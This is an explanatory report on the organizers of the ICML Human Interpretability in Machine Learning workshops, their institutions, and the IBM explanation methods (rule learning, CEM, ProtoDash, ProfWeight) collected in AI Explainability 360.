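# Organizers of the ICML Human Interpretability in Machine Learning workshops: their institutions, research and link to AI Explainability 360

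## Who organized each workshop, and from which institution

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) was a series of one-day meetings on how people can understand machine learning models. It ran from 2016 to 2020 at the annual International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its main organizers were Been Kim, who spent most of those years at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups; Kush Varshney, Dmitry Malioutov, Amit Dhurandhar and Dennis Wei of IBM Research; and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In August 2019, between the fourth and fifth workshops, IBM Research released AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source toolkit of explanation methods. Dhurandhar, Varshney and Wei are among its authors.

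An ICML workshop is a small meeting within the conference, usually a day long, on a single topic. A few researchers, often from different institutions, choose the theme, speakers and papers. WHI started as one of twelve workshops on the same day in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016). The organizers argued that the advances in optimization and Bayesian inference behind black-box models, whose workings nobody can follow, could now serve interpretable models too. In ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017), they added that doctors, judges and executives were starting to rely on predictive models, and that high accuracy from a black box "offers little comfort to decision makers".

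### What interpretability meant in 2016

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a paper at the first WHI, addressed the lack of an agreed definition of interpretability. Lipton reviewed the literature and found researchers who called their models interpretable without defining the term. They also wanted interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, to find causes in data, to know whether a model would still work when conditions changed, to inform a human decision-maker, or to check for discrimination. Lipton thought all of these reasons came from a mismatch between a model's score on test data and the real consequences of using it.

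The clearest example comes from work by Rich Caruana, whom the organizers had invited to speak that day. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so someone has to inspect the model itself.

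Lipton divided the proposed meanings of interpretability into transparency (how does the model work?) and post-hoc explanation (what else can one learn from it?). Transparency can mean that a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, that each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or that one can prove things about the training algorithm, such as that it reaches a unique solution. A model can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the training of linear models is well understood, but nobody can keep thousands of hand-built inputs in mind at once. Lipton also argued that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. This is relevant to the IBM organizers, who built classifiers out of rules. Malioutov and Meel (2018) acknowledge in *MLIC* that a rule with hundreds of clauses is not interpretable even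 if each clause is.

The organizers' work relies on a few terms from this debate. A *directly interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to read as it stands, such as a short list of rules. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training. An explanation is *local* if it covers one prediction and *global* if it covers the model's whole behavior. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network. A note telling one applicant that her debt ratio counted most against her is post-hoc and local. A small decision tree that imitates the network across all applications is post-hoc and global. If the bank replaced the network with the tree, it would have a directly interpretable model. IBM's papers on its toolkit use "explainability" to mean interpretability.

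Lipton was wary of post-hoc methods. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output, but it explains the output only locally, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Worse, a developer who tunes explanations to please people may end up with plausible but wrong explanations.

### The roster

ICML's pages list the organizers for four of the five editions. These are the 2016 list, the 2017 program, *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), and a 2020 page on which ICML calls the meeting the fifth WHI. The 2020 call for papers (ICML, 2020) adds affiliations for that year. The 2018 names are those of the editors of *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018).

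| Edition | Date and place | Organizers and their affiliations at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (2016) | June 23, New York | Been Kim (Allen Institute for AI); Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney (IBM) |
| 2nd (2017) | August 10, Sydney | Kim (Google Brain); Malioutov and Varshney (IBM); Adrian Weller (Cambridge, Alan Turing Institute) |
| 3rd (2018) | July 14, Stockholm | Kim (Google Brain); Varshney (IBM); Weller (Cambridge, Alan Turing Institute) |
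| 4th (2019), within Human in the Loop Learning | June 14, Long Beach, California | Kim (Google Brain); Varshney (IBM); Weller (Cambridge, Alan Turing Institute); with Sarah Bird, Joseph Gonzalez, Yangqing Jia, Xin Wang (listed twice), Fisher Yu and Shanghang Zhang |
| 5th (2020) | July 17, online | Umang Bhatt and Weller (Cambridge); Amit Dhurandhar, Varshney and Dennis Wei (IBM); Kim (Google Brain); Alice Xiang (Partnership on AI) |

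Four IBM researchers helped organize WHI over its lifetime. IBM supplied two of the three organizers in 2016, two of four in 2017, one of three in 2018 and three of seven in 2020. Malioutov had left before Dhurandhar and Wei, who were organizers only in 2020, joined. Only Kim and Varshney were organizers every year. Weller joined in 2017; on the day of the first WHI he was running another ICML workshop, on the reliability of machine learning outside the laboratory. Bhatt and Xiang were full organizers of the fifth edition. Xiang's employer, the Partnership on AI, is a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with academic and civil-society groups.

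In 2016 and 2017, the same people organized the workshop and edited its proceedings. For 2018, two of the three editors are separately confirmed as organizers. Kim lists that year's workshop among those she co-organized, and so does Varshney (2026), in a curriculum vitae from May 2026. Weller probably helped organize the 2018 workshop too, but the only evidence is that he edited the proceedings. The list of editors also does not rule out another organizer, such as Malioutov.

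The organizers of the 2019 workshop, Human in the Loop Learning, described it as a joint effort between the fourth WHI and a workshop on interactive data analysis systems. They widened the subject to any system in which a person is an integral part of the process, including data labeling and interactive training. Going by the schedule, the time set aside for interpretability was mainly in the afternoon, with an hour of contributed talks followed by 75 minutes with Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley on California's Senate Bill 10, a law on pretrial release and detention. Varshney lists the 2019 workshop on his CV under the joint name and doesn't include it in his WHI years. WHI therefore met four or five times, depending on whether 2019 is counted, though the organizers called 2020 the fifth.

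### Where Kim, Weller and Malioutov worked

Kim had not yet joined Google when the series began. In June 2016 ICML listed her affiliation as the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research institute in Seattle, and a speaker biography from the conference organizer MLconf also places her there before Google Brain. The only source that dates the move is DeepAI's *Been Kim*, a profile on a third-party site, which gives 2017 but no month. This is weak evidence, so she was probably at Google Brain by the August 2017 workshop. Stanford Law School's *Been Kim*, a speaker page for a 2018 conference, confirms that she was there by that year.

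Weller also had a post at the Alan Turing Institute, although the 2020 call for papers lists only Cambridge. In February 2018 the Cambridge Machine Learning Group announced his new post at the institute in *Dr Adrian Weller appointed as Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and a notice from the company Aitia (2018) described him as already a Turing Fellow. He kept his Cambridge research position throughout. Later Cambridge biographies still give him a senior role at the Turing, so the organizers most likely just chose to print his Cambridge affiliation in the call.

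Malioutov's departure from IBM is harder to date. Malioutov and Meel's paper, posted in December 2018, lists him at IBM's T. J. Watson center, but with an MIT alumni email address rather than an IBM one. *Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics*, a 2023 paper by Malioutov, Dash and Wei, lists Dash and Wei at IBM Research but gives only "Scarsdale", a suburb of New York, for Malioutov. He probably left between the two papers, though he may have left a little before the first, because authors often list the affiliation they had when they did the work.

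### What the organizers did

The organizers mostly did the usual work of running a small conference. They asked for papers of four to six pages in ICML's template for anonymous submissions, and took unfinished work, position papers and statements of open problems as well as finished results. ICML set a May 1 deadline on its site for the 2018 workshop and promised decisions by May 22. In 2020, submissions were due by June 22 and authors heard back by July 8, nine days before the event.

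Accepted authors presented their work in a short talk or, in some years, a poster. The 2017 program had nine contributed talks in 15-minute slots, and the 2018 program had seventeen. Some of these talks covered the organizers' own work. Weller spoke about transparency in 2017, and Varshney and Kim each had a co-authored paper on the 2018 schedule. Dhurandhar co-wrote a WHI paper with three colleagues three years before he became an organizer.

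The invited speakers in 2016 included the economist Susan Athey, the psychologist Jacob Feldman, and the computer scientists Caruana, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. The 2017 speakers were David Sontag, Pang Wei Koh and Tony Jebara. Jebara, who had supervised Weller's doctorate at Columbia, talked about causal models at Netflix. Cynthia Rudin, Barbara Engelhardt, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg spoke in 2018. The 2017 and 2018 workshops each closed with a panel. Weller moderated the 2017 panel of Kim, Varshney, Jebara and Bernhard Schölkopf. The 2018 panelists were Wallach, Rudin and Wattenberg, none of whom was an organizer.

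WHI's proceedings were non-archival, so a paper in them did not count as a formal publication and its author could still submit it elsewhere. Authors put their papers on the preprint server arXiv, and the organizers posted a page of links there instead of printing a volume. Varshney submitted the first such page, the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), two weeks after the New York meeting. The *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists nine papers. One of them, on explaining how a learning system chooses which data to ask for, went on to a conference on fairness and accountability in 2018.

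It is unclear who paid for the workshops. The organizers acknowledged "generous support" on the 2018 site without naming a sponsor, and ICML's program entries for the other years list none.

### The 2020 focus on practice

For the fifth edition, the organizers chose a special focus, Interpretability in Practice. They encouraged papers on applications, requirements and tools for particular groups of users, such as lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. They kept all ten topics from 2017, nearly word for word, and added three about use: experience of deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models that an auditor can check, and interdisciplinary work on transparency.

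The speakers were Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Berkman Klein Center, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, Li Xuchun of the AI office at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the country's central bank), the Harvard computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and the statistician Donald Rubin. The meeting took place online, starting at 10 a.m. in central Europe and 1 a.m. in California.

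### Where the organizers are now

Kim is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to her own page. Varshney has been an IBM Fellow since April 2024 and, according to IBM's *Kush R Varshney, PhD*, leads IBM Research's strategy on trustworthy AI from the Watson center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Weller is a Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, according to the Bennett School's undated biography, *Dr Adrian Weller*. Wei was at IBM Research in 2023 and is probably still there, since he and Varshney are co-authors of a toolkit paper for a July 2026 conference. In July 2020, the latest date for which their posts are confirmed, Dhurandhar was at IBM Research AI, Bhatt at Cambridge and Xiang at the Partnership on AI. Malioutov's current employer is unknown; the latest record of him, from 2023,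 lists "Scarsdale".

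## How the IBM organizers' rules and contrastive explanations work

Malioutov, Varshney and Wei worked on short rules that a person can read and use in place of a black-box model. Dhurandhar's best-known method instead explains a black-box model's individual predictions.

### Why Varshney wanted readable models

In a paper at the 2018 workshop, Varshney answered the common objection that an interpretable model must give up some accuracy. He argued that a person usually makes the final decision when the stakes are high, so the relevant accuracy is that of the person and the model together.

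In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) treated a model and the person using it as two sensors, and studied them with distributed detection, a theory of how separate sensors should combine what they observe. The model computes how strongly its data favor one answer over the other, rounds the result to one of a fixed number of levels, and passes that level to the person, who combines it with her own information to decide. A black box has two levels, yes and no, and an interpretable model has more. For example, a loan officer who knows that the model only narrowly favored rejection can let a good interview tip the decision, but if she sees only "reject", she can't tell whether the interview should change it.

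They proved that extra levels raise the Chernoff information, a measure of how well the combined evidence separates the two possible answers, and so lower the best achievable error rate. This holds however noisy the person's own information is. The proof assumes that the person weighs the evidence perfectly, that her information is independent of the model's given the true answer, and that training data are unlimited.

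Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that a black box would also count as interpretable if someone divided its score into three bands. So the proof is a good argument for giving decision-makers more than a yes or no, but it doesn't show that they need rules, because a confidence score would be enough.

### One-level rules as group testing

The work on rules had started earlier. A one-level rule joins yes-or-no conditions using only ANDs or only ORs. *Exact Rule Learning via Boolean Compressed Sensing* (Malioutov and Varshney, 2013) treats the search for such a rule as a group testing problem. In group testing, a laboratory mixes blood from several people and tests the mixture, which is positive if any of them is infected. With well-chosen mixtures, the laboratory can identify the infected people without testing everyone separately. In rule learning, each training example corresponds to a mixture,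 the conditions true of it correspond to the people in the mixture, and its label corresponds to the test result. The conditions in the hidden OR rule correspond to the infected people. The same method can learn an AND rule if every condition and label is replaced with its opposite.

Su, Wei and colleagues (2015) restate the 2013 method in full in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*. Each condition has a weight of 1 if it is in the rule and 0 if not. The program minimizes the total error plus a small penalty for each condition used. A positive example adds 1 to the error if no condition in the rule is true of it, and a negative example adds 1 for every condition in the rule that is true of it. Finding the best set of zeros and ones is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Malioutov and Varshney therefore let the weights take any value between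 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, but the solution may contain fractions that then need rounding.

Malioutov and Varshney showed that the linear program still recovers the true rule exactly if the table of examples and features meets certain requirements. The standard requirement in group testing is that the table is *K-disjunct*, where K is the number of conditions in the rule. This means that for any K conditions and any other condition, some example meets the other condition and none of the K. If the labels contain no errors, a K-disjunct table guarantees exact recovery. Some negative example meets each condition outside the rule and so eliminates it, while each condition in the rule must stay because some positive example meets no other condition in the rule.

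Real data often don't meet this condition. If "income under $30,000" and "income under $40,000" are both features, anyone who meets the first also meets the second. The guarantee helps explain why the relaxation can work, but it doesn't cover a rule learned from actual loan records.

### Two-level rules

A two-level rule can express conditions such as "A and B, or C and D", which a one-level rule can't. If the features include negations, a two-level rule can represent any yes-or-no function of them. In 2013 Malioutov and Varshney built two-level rules greedily. They learned one clause, removed the examples it covered, and learned the next clause from the rest, without going back to improve earlier clauses.

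*Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, which Su, Wei and colleagues (2016) presented at the first WHI, describes a way to optimize all the clauses against one objective. They measured each error by the smallest number of changes that would make the rule classify the example correctly, so a near miss counts less. One of their two algorithms revises a single clause while holding the others fixed. The other alternates between assigning examples to clauses and relearning every clause. Both use the 2013 linear program as a component.

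They tested the algorithms on ten public datasets, with at most five clauses per rule. The table compares the alternating algorithm with one-level rules and with C5.0, a decision-tree program they ran in rule-set mode. Errors are averages on held-out data.

| Dataset | One-level rule: error | Two-level rule: error (features used) | C5.0: error (features used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian liver patients | 28.6% | 28.6% (0) | 30.5% (45.5) |
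| Ionosphere radar | 9.7% | 11.4% (12.9) | 7.4% (13.6) |
| Liver disorders | 45.8% | 39.1% (7.7) | 36.5% (46.6) |
| MAGIC telescope | 23.6% | 17.0% (22.3) | 14.1% (366.7) |
| Musk molecules | 8.4% | 3.6% (63.7) | 3.1% (155.1) |
| Parkinson's | 16.4% | 15.9% (12.6) | 16.4% (16.6) |
| Pima diabetes | 27.2% | 23.8% (2.0) | 24.9% (38.2) |
| Sonar | 34.6% | 25.5% (23.6) | 25.0% (27.3) |
| Blood donors | 23.8% | 23.8% (0) | 21.7% (6.7) |
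| Breast cancer | 9.3% | 6.5% (11.9) | 6.5% (15.8) |

The second level lowered the error on seven datasets and raised it on one. C5.0 was more accurate on six of the ten, but its rules were often hard to read. The two zeros are for datasets on which the algorithm learned an empty rule. Such a rule is as simple as possible, but it gives everyone the same answer and so explains nothing about any patient. On the liver patient dataset, it was still more accurate than C5.0, which used 45 features.

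One of the learned rules predicts Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. It flags anyone whose "fractal scaling exponent" is above −6.7, or who meets four other conditions, including a highest pitch below 236.4 Hz and a lowest pitch below 181 Hz. Su and colleagues say this fits what doctors know about the voices of Parkinson's patients. A doctor can easily follow the rule's logic but may not know what a fractal scaling exponent is.

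### Building rules by column generation

Rule learners before 2018 usually restricted the search by fixing the number of clauses or choosing only from a list of common patterns. They did this because the number of possible clauses roughly doubles with each added feature, reaching about 10³⁰ for a hundred yes-or-no features. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, searched this whole space without listing every clause. Column generation is an old technique from operations research for problems with too many variables to write down, and here each possible clause is a variable.

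IBM later put a lighter version of the method into AI Explainability 360. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, give its objective, which in words is to minimize:

(missed positives ÷ n) + (wrongly covered negatives ÷ n) + (a charge for each clause in the rule)

Here n is the number of training examples. A negative example counts once for every clause that wrongly covers it. Each clause adds a fixed penalty plus an amount for each of its conditions. Instead of this penalty, the 2018 version set an upper limit on the rule's total complexity.

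Suppose a bank has ten past applicants and wants a rule that picks out those who repaid. A clause with two conditions selects no one who failed to repay, but it misses one applicant who did repay. A second clause, with three conditions, would select only her. Assume that each clause and each condition adds the same penalty.

| Charge | Without the second clause | With the second clause |
|---|---|---|
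| 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21 |

The program adds the second clause when the penalty is 0.01, but at 0.03 it leaves the clause out and the error remains. The result changes at 0.025, where the clause's four penalties add up to 0.1, the same as one error in ten.

The program can't try every clause like this, so it runs a loop:

1. Solve the problem for a small set of clauses, letting each clause be partly in the rule.
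2. Use that solution to search for a missing clause that would lower the total.
3. Add the clause to the set and go back to step 1, until the search finds no more.
4. Choose the final rule from the clauses collected, with each one now fully in or fully out.

The search in step 2 uses the dual values found by solving the small problem. Each positive example's dual value is the amount the total would fall if the rule no longer had to cover that example. A new clause is worth adding if the dual values of the positives it covers sum to more than its charge plus the amount any negatives it covers would add to the total. In the bank's case, the missed applicant has a dual value of 0.10. The second clause would add 0.04 to the total at the lower charge and 0.12 at the higher one, so it is worth adding only at the lower charge, as the table shows.

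If an exact solver proves that no improving clause exists, the result also bounds how good any rule could be on the training data. Dash and colleagues sometimes used this bound to show that their rule was the best possible. This was practical only for small datasets, with up to about two thousand examples and a few hundred features. For larger ones they used time limits, random samples and a heuristic search. Guaranteeing the best rule would require a further search procedure on top of the loop. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), which extends the method to fair rules, sets that procedure aside as too slow in practice. The toolkit's version can't prove that a rule is the best possible, because it replaces the commercial solver with a heuristic that is free to run. In tests by Arya and colleagues, its rules were somewhat worse than those of the 2018 version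 but better than those of the earlier methods, including the two algorithms from the first WHI.

Dash and colleagues tested their method on 15 datasets. It gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of them, while none of three recent competing methods did so on more than two. When tuned for accuracy alone, it was about as accurate as RIPPER, a strong rule learner from 1995, and sometimes produced much simpler rules. On a bank-marketing dataset, both were about 90% accurate, but RIPPER's rules had an average complexity (clauses plus conditions) of 56, compared with 10 for the new method.

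They also compared the rules with a random forest, an uninterpretable model that averages many decision trees. The forest was more accurate on ten of the 15 datasets, but never by more than 3.6 percentage points, and the rules were more accurate on the other five. However, some of the accurate rule sets were long. On two datasets their average complexity was 124, which makes them hard to read.

### The FICO credit challenge

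In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest on explainable models. Entrants had to predict whether applicants for a home equity line of credit would repay, and to explain both individual predictions and the model as a whole. The IBM team used column generation to build its entry, a model with only two rules of three conditions each. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the model was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

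The entry came first in the contest's empirical evaluation. FICO showed data scientists who knew the field the explanations without the model's predictions, and asked them to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed the other 30%. FICO describes the same two criteria in its announcement but published no scores, so the margin of victory is unknown.

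This scoring favors a model that a person can apply in her head, which is easy with six conditions. The score is good evidence that people could follow the model. But the data scientists were predicting the model's output, not whether the applicant would repay, so the contest didn't test whether the rules would improve lending decisions.

### Contrastive explanations

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) in *Explanations based on the Missing*. It explains single predictions of a black-box neural network without replacing the network. The paper starts from how doctors justify a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, but flu is much more likely if she has no chills and isn't bringing up sputum. The symptoms she has are *pertinent positives*, whose presence is enough to support the diagnosis. The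 symptoms she lacks are *pertinent negatives*, which would change the diagnosis if they were present. CEM finds the equivalent of both for a network's prediction.

To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches for a small addition to the input that changes the predicted class. It minimizes a sum of four terms:

- a penalty that stays high until some other class overtakes the original one;
- the total size of the changes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so that the explanation involves few features;
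- the sum of the squared changes, which discourages any single large change;
- optionally, a measure of how unrealistic the altered input is.

The last term uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs but rebuilds unusual ones poorly. To find a pertinent positive, CEM searches only the features already in the input for the smallest part that is enough by itself to produce the original class.

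Suppose a bank's neural network turns down an applicant who has three missed payments and no guarantor. CEM might find that two missed payments alone would be enough for a rejection (the pertinent positive) and that a guarantor would have reversed the decision (the pertinent negative). The applicant learns what counted against her and what she could do about it.

It can be hard to define "absent" for CEM, which treats some value of each feature as no signal and only allows additions to it. For handwritten digits, the black background is a sensible choice. The choice is less clear for loans. If zero means absent, removing an applicant's credit history gives her a history of zero years, which is itself a reason to reject her. Less debt might also reverse a decision, but CEM can suggest that reduction as a pertinent negative only if the developer reverses the feature's coding so that less debt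 counts as an addition.

In the most useful test, a neural network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Two established methods that score how much each feature contributed, LIME and LRP, reached 86.6% and 88.2% on the positives and offered no equivalent of the negatives. CEM's lead on the positives amounts to only one or two invoices, so its main advance is the pertinent negatives. Arya and colleagues report that in a later use at a company's IT division, experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, against 40% for an earlier approach similar to LIME.

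Dhurandhar and colleagues also fed the altered inputs back into their networks. The pertinent positives kept the original class and the pertinent negatives changed it every time. The way CEM selects them nearly guarantees this result, but it does mean that each explanation is true of the network. An explanation may not be true of the world, because the network itself can be wrong. One of the networks they explained classified brain scans as autistic or typical and was right only about 61% of the time.

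### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, an invited speaker at the 2018 workshop, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high, rather than explain black boxes afterward. The argument depends on whether black boxes are more accurate, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features, such as credit or criminal records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and improve accuracy by more than that. Rudin suspects that simple, accurate models are common, because limited data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and at least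 one of them is likely to be simple.

The IBM results mostly support this, since Rudin would expect the random forest's lead over the rules to be small. On the FICO data, Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models, and a Duke team that included Rudin won a separate prize with an interpretable model. IBM's two rules did score about two points lower, so extreme simplicity can lower performance somewhat even if interpretability as such does not.

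Rudin also argues that an explanation can be unfaithful to the model it describes. If a simple model imitates a black box and agrees with it 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. The imitation may also rely on different features. For example, an imitation of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may use race, because race is correlated with both. This objection is strong against imitation models but much weaker against CEM, which queries the network itself.

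CEM is more open to Rudin's criticism of counterfactual explanations, such as telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) treats finding a pertinent negative as equivalent to finding a counterfactual, so the same criticism applies. Rudin points out that the smallest change for the computer may not be the smallest for the applicant. Also, a loan officer who knows something that isn't in the data still can't tell how much it should change the result. In Varshney's 2018 model, a person likewise combines the machine's output with her own information, and a readable rule helps her more than a list of changes.

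The reasons for keeping both kinds of method are mainly practical. Arya and colleagues describe a bank that wants to keep its existing loan process, which combines models with business rules. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of that process, whether or not a better process could replace it. Images also need a different method, because rules over individual pixels would make little sense. Rudin proposes a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples. These networks have been about as accurate as the original networks, though harder to train.

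For loans, bail or medical records, Rudin has the better argument. The evidence suggests that a readable model will usually lose little or no accuracy, so developers should try one first. CEM is most useful for images and text, and for systems that someone has to explain but can't replace. Rudin's own proposals would still allow some black boxes. One would forbid them in certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder one would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

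## What AI Explainability 360 contains and how it connects to the workshops

IBM Research released AIX360 in August 2019 with eight explanation methods and two metrics for scoring explanations. Arya and colleagues designed it for people whose jobs require different explanations. The methods include the column-generated rules and the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). For seven of the eight methods, at least one past or future WHI organizer co-wrote the original paper.

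| Method | What the user gets | WHI organizers among its inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Column-generated Boolean rules | A short rule that serves as the model | Wei |
| Generalized linear rule models | A model that adds up weighted rules and can also predict numbers | Wei |
| ProtoDash | Typical or similar examples from the data, each with a weight | Dhurandhar |
| ProfWeight | A simple model that a neural network has helped to make more accurate | Dhurandhar |
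| Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) | A prediction with a reason, in the words of the people who supplied the training data | Dhurandhar, Varshney, Wei |
| CEM | What would have to be present or absent for the prediction to stay or change | Dhurandhar |
| CEM with monotonic attribute functions | The same for complex images, in terms of attributes a person would recognize | Dhurandhar |
| DIP-VAE | Independent features of images, some of which may mean something to a person | None |

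IBM added LIME and SHAP in the second release, bringing the toolkit to ten methods. Both score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, across all possible orders of adding the features.

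### Matching explanations to people

Arya and colleagues arranged the methods in a small decision tree to help users choose among them. Users decide whether they want to understand a dataset or a model, whether they care about one prediction or the model's whole behavior, and whether the model itself should be readable or a separate method should explain it. The toolkit had no methods for three branches of the tree: interactive explanations, explanations of how data are distributed, and visualizations of a whole model.

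Their main example is a bank's loan process, in which three people have different questions:

- A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant named Alice. The tree leads to ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants whom the bank also approved. If past officers wrote down their reasons, TED could give a reason in the same language.
- Bob, a rejected applicant, wants to know what he could change. The tree leads to CEM.
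- A bank executive wants to know whether the model's recommendations are generally reasonable. The tree leads to ProfWeight, although column-generated rules would also work if the bank trained them on the model's predictions.

### How ProtoDash and ProfWeight work

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, describe a way to pick a few examples, called prototypes, that represent a larger set. Each prototype has a weight of zero or more, which shows how much of the set it represents. ProtoDash adds one prototype at a time. It gives each candidate this score:

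(average similarity to the examples it should represent) − (for each prototype already chosen, its weight × its similarity to the candidate, all added up)

The candidate with the highest score becomes a prototype. ProtoDash then recalculates all the weights and repeats the process until it has enough prototypes. The subtraction keeps it from choosing near-duplicates.

Suppose the loan officer wants prototypes for Alice alone, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. Among past applicants, Ben has a similarity to Alice of 0.90, Carla 0.85 and Dan 0.50. ProtoDash picks Ben first and gives him a weight of 0.90. Carla's similarity to Ben is 0.95, so her score drops to 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.95 = −0.005. Dan's similarity to Ben is only 0.30, so his score is 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.23. ProtoDash therefore picks Dan next, even though Carla is much more similar to Alice.

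This variety is useful for summarizing a dataset, but a loan officer may prefer close matches. In IBM's online demonstration, the officer sees three past customers who resemble an applicant named Robert, and all three defaulted. Their similarity scores are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11, so only one is a close match. One person's default is weak evidence that Robert would default.

ProtoDash did well in a test with a large retailer. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used it to find the regular customers who best represented members of the loyalty program. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the program the following year. By comparison, the retailer knew of only 9,878 regular customers who had joined the year before, out of about 80 million customers in total.

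ProfWeight uses an accurate neural network to train a better simple model. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues attach small classifiers, called probes, to several of the network's layers (*Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, 2018). Each probe learns to predict the answer from its layer's output. Even the early probes give the right answer a high probability when an example is easy, while only the last probes, or none, do so when it is hard.

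ProfWeight averages these probabilities for each training example, leaving out probes that are less accurate than the simple model. The average becomes the example's weight when the simple model is retrained. If three probes assign the right answer probabilities of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, the example's weight is 0.85. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80 give a weight of 0.40. Examples that the simple model would probably get wrong therefore count less in the retraining.

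Dhurandhar and colleagues tested this at a chip factory by predicting whether an etching step had removed too much, too little, or the right amount of metal from a wafer. The neural network was 91.2% accurate, but the engineers preferred decision trees, and an ordinary tree was only 74.3% accurate. ProfWeight raised the tree's accuracy to 87.3%. Weighting the examples by the network's final confidence alone raised it to only 77.1%, probably because an accurate network is confident about nearly everything, so the weights hardly differ.

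However, ProfWeight is an odd choice for the bank executive. It trains the tree on the true outcomes rather than the network's predictions, so the tree need not repeat the network's mistakes. The executive wants to understand the bank's model, but would learn about a good alternative to it instead. Rules trained on the model's predictions would suit the executive better, although, as Rudin objects, an imitation can be wrong about the original.

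### Scoring an explanation

The two metrics apply to explanations that score the features behind a single prediction. For the faithfulness metric, the user first chooses a base value for each feature that stands for "no information", such as zero for a pixel in a grayscale image. The software replaces one feature with its base value, records the probability that the model still gives to its original answer, restores the feature, and moves on to the next. Then:

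faithfulness = −(correlation between the importance scores and the recorded probabilities)

Suppose an explanation of a loan rejection gives missed payments a score of 0.6, debt 0.3 and income 0.1. The probability of rejection is 0.40 without the missed payments, 0.70 without the debt and 0.85 without the income. The correlation between the scores and these probabilities is about −0.997. Faithfulness is the negative of this correlation, so it is about 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. If the scores for missed payments and income were swapped, faithfulness would be about −0.95.

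The second metric, monotonicity, starts with every feature at its base value and restores the features that support the prediction, from least to most important. The probability of the predicted class should rise at each step.

Arya and colleagues call these metrics proxies and say that the gold standard is usually evaluation by people. Faithfulness can mislead even as a test of what the model does, because it removes only one feature at a time. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has a missed payment or a bankruptcy. If an applicant has both, removing just one would not change the decision, so both would look unimportant. The result also depends on the base values, which are as hard to choose for loans as in CEM. A high score shows only that the explanation fits the model. The model may still be wrong about the applicant, and she may not understand the explanation.

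### The people behind the toolkit and the workshops

Dhurandhar, Varshney and Wei wrote the toolkit papers with 17 IBM colleagues. Malioutov, Kim and Weller were not coauthors. Varshney had already organized a WHI by the time of the release, but Dhurandhar and Wei first joined the organizers in 2020, so organizing the workshops can't have led to their work on AIX360. The toolkit could instead have influenced the 2020 workshop, since its organizers chose a focus on practice, but there is no direct evidence of that either.

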